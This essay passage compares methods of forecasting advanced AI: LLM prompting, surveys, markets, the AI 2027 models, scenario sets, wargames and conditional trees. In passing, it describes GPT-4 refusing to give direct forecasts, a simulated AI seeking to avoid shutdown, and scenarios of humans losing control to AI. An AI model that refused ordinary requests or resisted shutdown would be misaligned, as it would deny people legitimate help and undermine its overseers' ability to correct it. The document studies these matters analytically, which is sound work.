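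Stories seemed to help language models more directly. In mid-2023 Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022, after the models' training data ended. They either asked for a prediction or asked for a scene in which a family watches the Oscars and the presenter announces the winner. They put each request to each model 100 times. GPT-4 named the real winner this often:

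| Oscar | Asked directly | Asked for a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gap arises because GPT-4 often didn't give a single answer when asked directly. For Best Actor, it refused almost half the direct requests and often listed several names. It picked a single actor only 26 times and was right 19 times (73 per cent). Stories still did better, and for Best Actress they roughly doubled the success rate even excluding refusals. But 100 answers about one award test only one forecast, and stories made the weaker GPT-3.5 confidently wrong. It named J. K. Simmons as the Best Supporting Actor winner in 83 of 100 scenes, but he didn't win.

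The results for the economy were less impressive. GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation directly. When it wrote a speech for Jerome Powell, the head of America's central bank, its figures were on average closer to what consumers had expected than to actual inflation. Telling it about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which should have helped, made the figures less accurate.

A larger test gave the opposite result. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same news summaries in every version of a question. In the story version, two famous forecasters discuss the outcome on the day it becomes known. Lu scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores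 0.25.

On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the story. OpenAI's o3, the best when asked directly, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. On the other 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did worse. These models answered direct questions far more readily than GPT-4 had in 2023, so a story no longer had the advantage of getting them to answer.

The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment tested the kind of writing that led AI Futures Project to its verification problem. Lu's instructions placed the characters after the event and required that they never get things wrong. A model could follow these instructions by inventing an outcome without working out any of the steps that led to it.

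## Do surveys, markets and models avoid these distortions?

Researchers can forecast AI with a survey, a prediction market or a mathematical model without inventing a leading company, a crisis or an ending. This avoids most of the pressures that a story puts on a forecast. But their results depend on less visible choices, such as how they word a question or which numbers they guess, and these can matter more than a plot. Keeping the story in 2027 put *AI 2027* about a year ahead of its lead author's median, while in one survey, two wordings of nearly the same question gave medians 69 years apart.

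### Surveys

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and when they could do every job (the full automation of labour). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the median answers with those from a year earlier.

| Milestone | Median in 2022 survey | Median in 2023 survey |
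|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires businesses to adopt the machines. That can't explain much of the gap, since the survey question was about what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them.

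A storyteller who used both dates would have to say what happened between 2047 and 2116, and would soon notice that one of them must be wrong. Survey respondents only have to answer the question in front of them, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the results, and even then nobody has to resolve it.

The form of a question can change the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. Researchers can ask for the chance that AGI arrives by 2040, or for the year by which it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Experts in the 2023 survey gave inconsistent answers to the two forms, which someone with a settled probability curve in mind would not do. AI Futures Project concludes that most of them hadn't thought much about forecasting AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing the question differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even under a single definition.

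They also point out that forecasters often have different stages in mind. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 may mean that one company will have such a system by then. An economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 is predicting a later stage, so both could be right. This confusion is harder to sustain in a story, because the writer has to show the system being built and then who uses it.

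A big advantage of surveys over stories is that they can show how much people disagree. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released initial findings from a panel of experts whom it surveys repeatedly about AI. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. But for one milestone in mathematics, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. A median alone would have hidden that split, as a story with one date does.

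Large surveys also go out of date. In early 2026, the most recent one that Sarma and colleagues could cite was from 2023. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task differed by 13 years from the median a year earlier, so there was little reason to think researchers still held the same views more than two years later.

### Markets

Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold put a probability on an event, so they don't have to choose one version of the future. They can also change that probability as news comes in, whereas a published story stays fixed. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have been resolved, although most of those were short-term.

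"AGI" is too vague for a forecasting site to judge, so the site has to replace it with something a judge can check, such as whether an AI has passed a particular set of tests. The replacement is usually narrower than AGI and easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the forecasts on these sites earlier than those from surveys. They put Metaculus's median at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. A few weeks earlier, AI Futures Project had cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Different definitions could explain the entire gap between the 2030 and 2033 estimates.

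Prediction markets could never settle bets on some of the most important events in *AI 2027*. In the race ending, people lose control in December 2027 while almost nobody is worried, so no judge could have settled a question about it that month. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be at least as hard to settle, and nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. People who run markets can omit a likely event because it wouldn't leave a clear record, just as storytellers can omit one because it wouldn't make a good scene.

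Markets that use real money also have a problem with distant dates. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if AGI arrives by the end of 2045, and a trader in late 2026 thinks the true chance is 60 per cent. On average she would make 20 cents on her 40, a return of 50 per cent. If her money stays locked up for 19 years, that comes to about 2.2 per cent a year, and she could probably do better with a government bond. So she doesn't buy, and the price stays 20 points below her estimate.

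If few people trade, a rich investor can also move the price. Sarma and colleagues note that people with a stake in AI companies might want to do this to influence what others believe about AI's progress, in which case the market would help spread a story.

It is also unclear whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions about the end of human control. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with excellent forecasting records discussed the dangers of AI with subject experts for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially.

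### The first *AI 2027* model and its critic

The simplest model of AI's future uses only two numbers. In December 2025, AI Futures Project used an estimate that the leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, by the end of 2031. The group admits that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off. It still gives the calculation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

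That forecast has no characters or plot, but it extends a trend line as if nothing will interrupt it. Harms disliked the story for the same lack of surprises.

One version of the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland told AXRP that he gave 45 per cent of the weight to an exponential trend, in which each doubling of task length takes the same time. He gave another 45 per cent to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10 per cent to a trend that slows down.

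In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, much of it about the superexponential curve. In the model's central estimate, the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before (4.05 months, then 3.6, and so on). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45, months. After that, the task length is infinite, whether the AIs started with tasks of 15 minutes or of a billionth of a second.

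The date depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent, and the forecasters had treated that figure as if they knew it exactly. Other figures would have given very different dates:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time until task length is infinite | Date, counting from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 months | October 2032 |
| 10% | 45 months | January 2029 |
| 15% | 30 months | October 2027 |

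These dates leave out the extra speed that the model added for AIs helping with research, which would have made them all earlier.

The critic also showed that two curves fitted METR's past measurements about equally well, so the data couldn't show which was right. By 2030, the task length was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. A graph that the group had used to illustrate its forecast didn't come from the model, and its caption gave a figure of 15 per cent, not 10. Lifland compared the graph with real runs of the model and agreed that it wasn't representative.

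Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points and that the team had changed the model because of them. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already led Lifland to some of the model's problems. But Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work, and he rejected nearly all the arguments that such work has little value.

He also explained why he expects the trend to bend upwards. One day an AI will probably outperform the best human at tasks of every length, and its task length by METR's measure would then be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so at some point the real trend has to rise faster. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend eventually, but not that it will bend by 2027 or 2029. Lifland agrees that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and calls this one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree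 wildly about how long the tasks an AI can do must be before it can replace programmers.

The team first let the 10 per cent figure vary from one simulation to the next. In its later model, Lifland gives superexponential growth about 90 per cent of the weight, with a wide range of possible strengths. To choose that range, he asked himself how much harder it is to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks, and wrote down his answers before looking at what they implied. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted the past.

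A guess still has a large effect on the date, as titotal complained, but the spread of the results now shows this. Kokotajlo had expected AGI in 2027 before anyone built the model, so the guess didn't come from the model. Writing it down as a number let a stranger find it and work out what happens when it changes.

### How one number decides the shape of the future

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages:

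1. AI takes over all of a company's coding. The group extends METR's trend to estimate when, and adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI.
2. AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to investigate, designing experiments and learning from the results.
3. AI carries on improving itself without human researchers.

In the fastest simulations, the third stage takes months. In others it fizzles out, and superintelligence has to wait for more chips.

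Which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on two quantities, M and β. Suppose that better software lets a company get ten times as much out of each chip. Its new AIs have better research taste, so research effort grows by a factor of 10^M. But the company has also used up the easier ideas, so its next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much research as the last. Each tenfold gain therefore takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before, and each doubling takes 2^(β − M) times as long as the previous doubling.

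If M is greater than β, progress keeps getting faster until it reaches a physical limit. The group calls this a taste-only singularity, because it would happen even if the company got no more chips and no better at coding. If M is less than β, each gain takes longer than the last unless more computing power makes up the difference.

The next table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and leaves out physical limits and new chips. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty make it about a million times as efficient.

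| M − β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% as long as the last | 17 months | 22 months |
| 0 | As long as the last | 30 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 115% as long as the last | 5 years | 25 years |

With a value of 0.2, a committee might have to make its decision within weeks, while −0.2 would leave time for several elections, a treaty and debate over whether the treaty was working. A modeller who chooses between these values determines the pace of events nearly as much as a novelist does.

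The modeller doesn't have to choose only one, however. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, a taste-only singularity happened in 51 per cent of simulations. A single story can show only one of the two outcomes. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a different model with a similar threshold in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In that model, progress speeds up if a quantity called r is greater than 1. The estimate for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the chance that progress will speed up is about 60 per cent.

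Until recently, modellers had to rely on judgement to estimate how fast AI's research taste would improve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of it. They gave AI models eight research problems and had each model design experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI wrote the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn recorded how much computing time each AI needed to match the best expert's result.

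The best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, its estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

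The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, with good reason. In Kokotajlo's settings, research taste doubles with about every 8 points on an index of AI's general ability. The new estimate was 4.6 points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so the experiment can't rule out the old guess. When the researchers looked only at the AIs' final scores and ignored how much computing the AIs used, they found no speed-up.

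The tasks also left out choosing which problem to work on, which may be the most important part of research taste. The researchers classified 540 of the AIs' solutions and found none that introduced a new idea, though none of the human experts' solutions did either. Progress from combining known methods might slow once the good combinations run out.

Even so, a story can't easily use a measurement of this kind. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to stop the answers from leaking. But the two researchers can run it again on next year's models, and anyone can then put the new number into the AI Futures Model and get a new forecast the same day.

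The group's published forecasts also reflect its members' judgment, though. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about and a possible shortage of training data. He also raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo said the model conflicted with his intuition that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away. He mostly went with the model, but pointed out that he had written *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely from intuition and that it had done well.

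These adjustments are sensible, and the group explains them publicly. But a taste for good stories could still affect the final number through the intuition that the forecaster uses to correct the model.

### How a chart acquired a main character

The website for the AI Futures Model initially opened with a forecast based on Lifland's settings, because he was the model's first author. A note beside the graphs said so. Journalists still reported the forecast as Kokotajlo's, and in an interview with AXRP, Lifland attributed this to Kokotajlo being better known. AI Futures Project found the mistake in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. The two men's median dates for AGI were about four years apart at the time.

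The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The model estimates when AI will reach certain abilities, not whether it would then destroy anything. The headline writer gave the forecast a protagonist, a change of mind and an ending. To prevent further confusion, the group changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings.

Newspapers can turn a forecast into a story even when the forecaster didn't tell one. This distortion is easier to correct than it would be with a scenario, because readers can go back to the forecast's website, see whose numbers it uses and try different ones, though most people who read the headline presumably never did.

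### What all these methods lack

Sarma and colleagues found the same gaps in every method they looked at. Large language models wrote most of the first draft of their review under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it. They don't claim the review is systematic, but the gaps they list are easy to recognise.

No survey respondent, trader or modeller has a record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. They can point to their success with elections, benchmarks or revenue, and readers have to decide how much that counts. The tests used to track progress also become less useful over time. Scores on the leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release, and some of the questions leak into training data. Outsiders also can't continuously see what the newest models can do, so all three groups may miss the same secret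 advance.

The review also calls for independent checks on influential models, like the checks that climate and economic models get. A physicist working in their spare time did part of the checking of the original *AI 2027* model, after newspapers and a vice-president had already noticed the story.

Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if the forecasters had never seen each other's work. The methods are less independent than they look, although independence is the reason given in the review for treating the agreement as a stronger signal. Traders read the surveys, modellers look at the markets, and nearly everyone uses METR's measurements. If METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real work, many of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

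Sarma and colleagues argue that governments have made little use of forecasts partly because officials who know that an event has a 20 per cent chance still don't know whether anything they do would change it. The researchers recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast dates would shift if governments invested differently or reached an agreement. Answering these questions requires working out who would act and how others would respond, which brings back the actors and events that surveys, markets and models had removed.

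## Do sets of scenarios, exercises and branching trees do better than one story?

Forecasters can include actors and events without committing to a single plot. They can write several stories, have people act one out, or draw a tree in which each event may or may not happen. Each format reduces a plot's influence on the forecast, but somebody still has to choose the stories, rules or branches, and those choices can reintroduce the same storytelling conventions.

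### Five futures without odds

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with two endings each. The Centre stopped adding new material in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out.

| Future | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI hits technical limits | AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Criminals exploit freely available models |
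| Big AI: a few companies dominate | Digital workers drive growth at workers' expense | Even governments can't challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy: a major incident slows development | Progress continues under tight control | Competition starts up again |
| Arms Race: states back rival projects | War, after an invasion of Taiwan | A long standoff |
| Take-off: AI speeds up its own development | AI systems take control | Many developers share the lead |

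The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change an important decision, and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. Two of these are whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether any developer leads its competitors by a year or more. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers (2⁹). The Centre discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and drafted a year-by-year story for each type. Twenty experts then helped revise the stories.

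This method makes the choice of actors visible. *AI 2027* takes a leading company as given, but this method treats its existence as an open question, so a reader can consider what happens without one. By the Centre's definition, OpenBrain, the leading company in *AI 2027*, isn't a clear front-runner, because it leads by only three to nine months.

Choosing which combinations to discard still shapes the stories, much as plotting does. The Centre ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as such a high priority. That judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it is open to question because governments can panic about a technology that later disappoints them. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse matters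 more to policy, not because such futures are unlikely. Counting how many of the ten endings contain a disaster therefore doesn't show how likely one is.

The Centre considered giving each future a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take all of them seriously. A minister who hears that one future has a 60 per cent chance may well ignore the rest. But without probabilities, nobody can say how good the forecast was. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that actual progress has been speeding up. That evidence would count slightly in the Centre's favour if it had given Plateau a 10 per cent chance, and heavily against it if it had given 60 per cent.

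The Centre does make one judgement of likelihood. One of its main conclusions is that futures without major disruption are unlikely, but it gives no figure for that either.

Its charts also need careful reading. The Centre assumed that the computing power used in the largest training runs would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and it chose these rates to fit the stories. For *AI 2027*, the forecasts of computing power came before the story. The two projects also aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's experts, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s projections as an upper limit for its own.

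### Schwartz's plots

Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1980s, openly advised planners to borrow plots. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he gives most attention to three:

- **Winners and losers.** There isn't enough of something to go round, so one side can gain only at another's expense. Rivals form alliances, and conflict looks unavoidable.
- **Challenge and response.** People face a test they didn't choose, and overcoming it changes them.
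- **Evolution.** Things grow or decline slowly in one direction, often because of a new technology.

He adds several others, including revolution (a sudden break with the past), cycles, and the lone ranger, in which one person or a small group takes on a corrupt system.

It makes sense to try several plots, because a manager who has only imagined steady growth will read every piece of news as part of that story. Trying three plots on the same facts shows which facts the usual plot leaves out. Schwartz used stories to loosen people's assumptions, and didn't need any one of them to be probable.

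The Centre's futures fit his list easily. Arms Race is a story of winners and losers, Diplomacy one of challenge and response, Plateau one of evolution and Take-off one of revolution. *AI 2027* combines several plots, as two countries race each other and a lone ranger leaks the memo. The fit is only weak evidence that planners think in stock plots, because the categories are broad enough to cover almost anything.

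The details of Plateau are better evidence. AI progress stalls in this scenario, so it should be the least dramatic of the five. Yet its leading company, FrontierAI, bets everything in early 2027 on a "final hail-mary training run" with five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, the chief executive makes a stray remark about an AI winter and technology shares collapse. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December a group of researchers has broken its safeguards. A real plateau would more likely show up gradually, across several disappointing models from several companies, while people argued about whether it was happening.

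So a set of scenarios can multiply storytelling conventions instead of removing them. Conventions that appear in every story may do the most harm, because readers can mistake repetition for confirmation. If all five scenarios had one leading company, a reader might conclude that a leader was almost certain, even though the writers had included one only because it made each story easier to write.

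The Centre's set still improves on a single story. It includes a quiet future, which hardly anyone would write on its own. In the happier ending of Plateau, AI in 2029 is just another tool, and most people have had time to adapt. A set can also include conflicting predictions, while the writer of a single story has to choose one. The Centre first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After reviewers suggested a long standoff, it kept both outcomes.

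### What changes when the writers change

A set of scenarios by one team still reflects that team's habits. *Anticipating Impacts* instead drew on many writers, paying people across the European Union in August and September 2023 to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. Removing entries that were off topic or looked machine-written left 119 stories: 35 by ordinary news consumers, 41 by content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by people who worked in information technology.

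The harms differed between the groups. News consumers wrote most about damage to people's well-being, such as depression after online harassment. Content creators went into much more detail about declining journalism. The technology workers wrote about hacking and were by far the most likely to have a technical fix solve the problem. The groups also disagreed about a proposed European rule requiring labels on AI-made content. Of the content creators, 29 per cent thought it wouldn't help in their story, compared with 15 per cent of news consumers, although that is only 11 people against 5.

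Other harms hardly varied between groups. All three groups wrote about lost jobs, false news and political polarisation, which the press already covered often. None of the 119 authors mentioned AI's harm to the environment, although experts often do. Many authors can therefore overlook the same harm, and a harm that appears in many stories may just be one that many people had read about.

The study can't show how much of the variation came from the writers themselves, because the author and the viewpoint changed together. People in a trial had struggled with unfamiliar characters, so the researchers told each group to make the main character one of their own. News consumers, for example, wrote about news consumers. A technology worker asked to write about a reader might have noticed the depression too.

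Storytelling conventions also persisted when the authors changed. The stories repeatedly featured a brave investigative journalist fighting misinformation. The instructions required characters and a plot, and the top tenth of the stories, judged partly on creativity, earned a £2 bonus.

### Exercises: players, turns and a referee

In a tabletop exercise, the author gives up control of what the characters do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about the race to build advanced AI. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. A turn goes roughly like this:

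1. The teams negotiate with each other, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies. It doesn't know what the others have chosen, and can keep its own choices secret.
3. A facilitator decides the results of all the actions together, taking account of each team's money and power and sometimes rolling dice, and then tells the players what has happened to the world.

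A lone author can easily fail to notice when one side stays passive only because the plot requires it. Exercises prevent this by giving each side a player who is trying to win. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 lets people shut it down without much of a fight, as Kokotajlo has admitted. A player in charge of Agent-4 would have looked for a way to avoid being shut down.

The format affected how the *AI 2027* team represented the American companies, which it keeps separate in its exercises, while its story has a single leader. Adding a company to an exercise takes only another player, who decides what the company does, whereas a story's writer has to work out everything the company does and how everyone else responds.

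Exercises simplify different things than stories do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in one based on *AI 2027*, with about a dozen players and half-hour rounds that each covered a few months. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he recalls that one man played the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to set its values, which put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Another roll could have given the AI different values, whereas the story had to give Agent-4 one set of goals. But Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so the game has the same problem Campbell described to Vinge.

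### What the referee decides

The organisers of an exercise set some of its most important assumptions in advance. In Adler's game, AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did to each other. Such a game can suggest how people might behave if AI moved that fast, but it isn't evidence that AI will move that fast. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* deliberately made progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid change seriously. Five years later, they were chagrined to find that the exaggerated pace had been more accurate than those forecasts.

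According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the game took shape, early games typically continued until someone developed radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A game with that rule is very unlikely to end in an AI winter.

The facilitator's judgement can turn an assumption into a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in the game nationalise AI companies more easily in China than in the United States. But when an American team attempts it, the facilitator requires extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. They also report that companies usually outpace regulators, and explain that they designed the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. Both claims may be true in the real world, but the games can't confirm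 them. The three facilitators, who all helped create the game, acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions.

One result depended more on the players. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew a good deal about the dangers. Even this result is hard to apply to real companies, because the game rewards players for reaching transformative AI first and they face no real danger when they gamble with humanity.

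Players also bring their own expectations. Those with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, and those from policy or business on regulation and markets. Many resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, which the facilitators thought might show either good judgement or a lack of imagination. Nobody seems to have tested how much players take from films and novels, but someone with half an hour to invent China's response to a stolen AI will probably use whatever comes to mind first, and for many people that could be the plot of a thriller.

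Forecasters' own stories could have the same effect. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. These players have probably now read *AI 2027*. If they steer a game towards a stolen model and a secret AI, and a forecaster then bases another scenario on that game, *AI 2027* will look better supported than it is.

Exercises are more reliable when the organisers supply a crisis and want to know only how people would cope. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise in which a powerful model that anyone can download begins to spread in the second turn. Participants suggested measures such as simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. That advice could be useful even if the crisis has only a 5 per cent chance of happening.

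### A tree that can be wrong

A branching tree includes the events of a story and also what happens if each one doesn't occur. Here is an example with invented numbers and three events: AI automates most AI research by the end of 2028, a company has to disable an AI that has been seeking power by the end of 2030, and people lose control of AI during the 2030s.

| Research automated? | Power-seeking AI disabled? | Chance of getting here | Chance of then losing control | Chance of the whole path |
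|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (40%) | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Yes (50%) | No (60%) | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |

The probabilities multiply along each row, so the path in the top row has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. A dated AI narrative would describe only that path. Adding up the last column gives a 10.4 per cent chance of losing control by any path, so more than two-fifths of the risk comes from paths the narrative would leave out.

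With a tree, the forecaster also commits to changing her estimate by a particular amount. Her estimate of losing control should rise from 10.4 to 18 per cent if AI has automated research by the end of 2028, and fall to 2.8 per cent if it hasn't. If the automation hasn't happened and she still says 10 per cent in 2029, other people can fairly ask what else has changed, so they can find an inconsistency without waiting until 2040.

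The Forecasting Research Institute has built trees like this from interviews. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three forecasters with excellent records for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events with at least a 10 per cent chance of happening would change that estimate most. Each link in their trees shows the factor by which an event raises or lowers the probability of the outcome. In the example above, automated research would multiply the chance of losing control by about 1.7, and having to disable an AI would multiply it by about 1.7 again, to 30 per cent.

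The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously disempowered people in some country, for example by preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The theory of gradual disempowerment lacks thresholds of this sort. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

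The most informative question in that comparison was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be weak. Even so, learning the answer would remove, on average, only about 6 per cent of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. They couldn't name an event that would settle the matter, as a turning point like the committee's vote can in a story. However, there were only eight forecasters, and they spent no more than a minute on each judgement.

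Story conventions shape trees too. By default, the interviewers asked each person for one plausible path of increasingly alarming signs at three successive dates, which follows the storytelling convention of rising conflict. The method also takes a lot of work, because each extra yes-or-no event can double the number of paths, so ten events can produce 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions for most uses.

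Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative events, and the chance of near-extinction if each one does or doesn't happen. The extinction question stays open until 2100, but long before then people will be able to check whether some of the four events have happened.

### Repairing a single story

Writers who still want one story, perhaps because people will read it, can borrow from these formats. Each repair costs something.

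Scenario writers could print probabilities beside their main claims, which would go further than *AI 2040*'s division into recommendations and predictions. *AI 2027* could have noted that Lifland gave Agent-4's particular goals a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Writers would have to state whether each probability takes the earlier events as given, and co-authors who disagree would need to print a range. Good estimates also require many forecasters. Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute) began with four scenarios set in 2030 and held a workshop to put probabilities on related questions. About 20 people came, but on average only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. Printing probabilities also makes the story worse, because readers are repeatedly reminded that the events may not happen.

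Writers could use dice to decide which surprises to include. They would list possible shocks, give each a monthly probability and roll for every month before starting to write. With a 3 per cent monthly chance, the story would probably contain a shock, and nobody would have chosen it to suit the plot. But a single set of rolls can be as unrepresentative as a single story, and the writers might be tempted to roll again if a shock spoiled their plot. Publishing the list and the rolls would discourage that. Writing up three sets of rolls would be better still, but it would take about three times the work.

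A list of choices made for the sake of the plot would take much less work to produce. For *AI 2027*, it could have included keeping the year 2027, keeping one leading company, and making the final attack quick and clean to save words. Readers have had to collect these admissions from interviews and comments, some made more than a year after publication. However, the list would show critics the forecast's weak points, and authors could include only the choices they had noticed making. They would need to write it as they went along, because people forget why they settled on a detail.

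The repair that takes the most work is a second version from another viewpoint. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame* did something similar with the *AI 2027* exercise. The organisers ran it once unchanged, then wrote a new scenario and brought in meat companies, animal advocates, funders and the media alongside governments and AI laboratories. This let players raise questions about farming that would hardly come up in a game about control of AI. A full written version could take as long to write as the original. If the same authors write it, they will probably carry over their assumptions about dates and capabilities. A new author might question those too, but changing several things at once, as Veld did, would leave readers unable to tell which differences came from the viewpoint.
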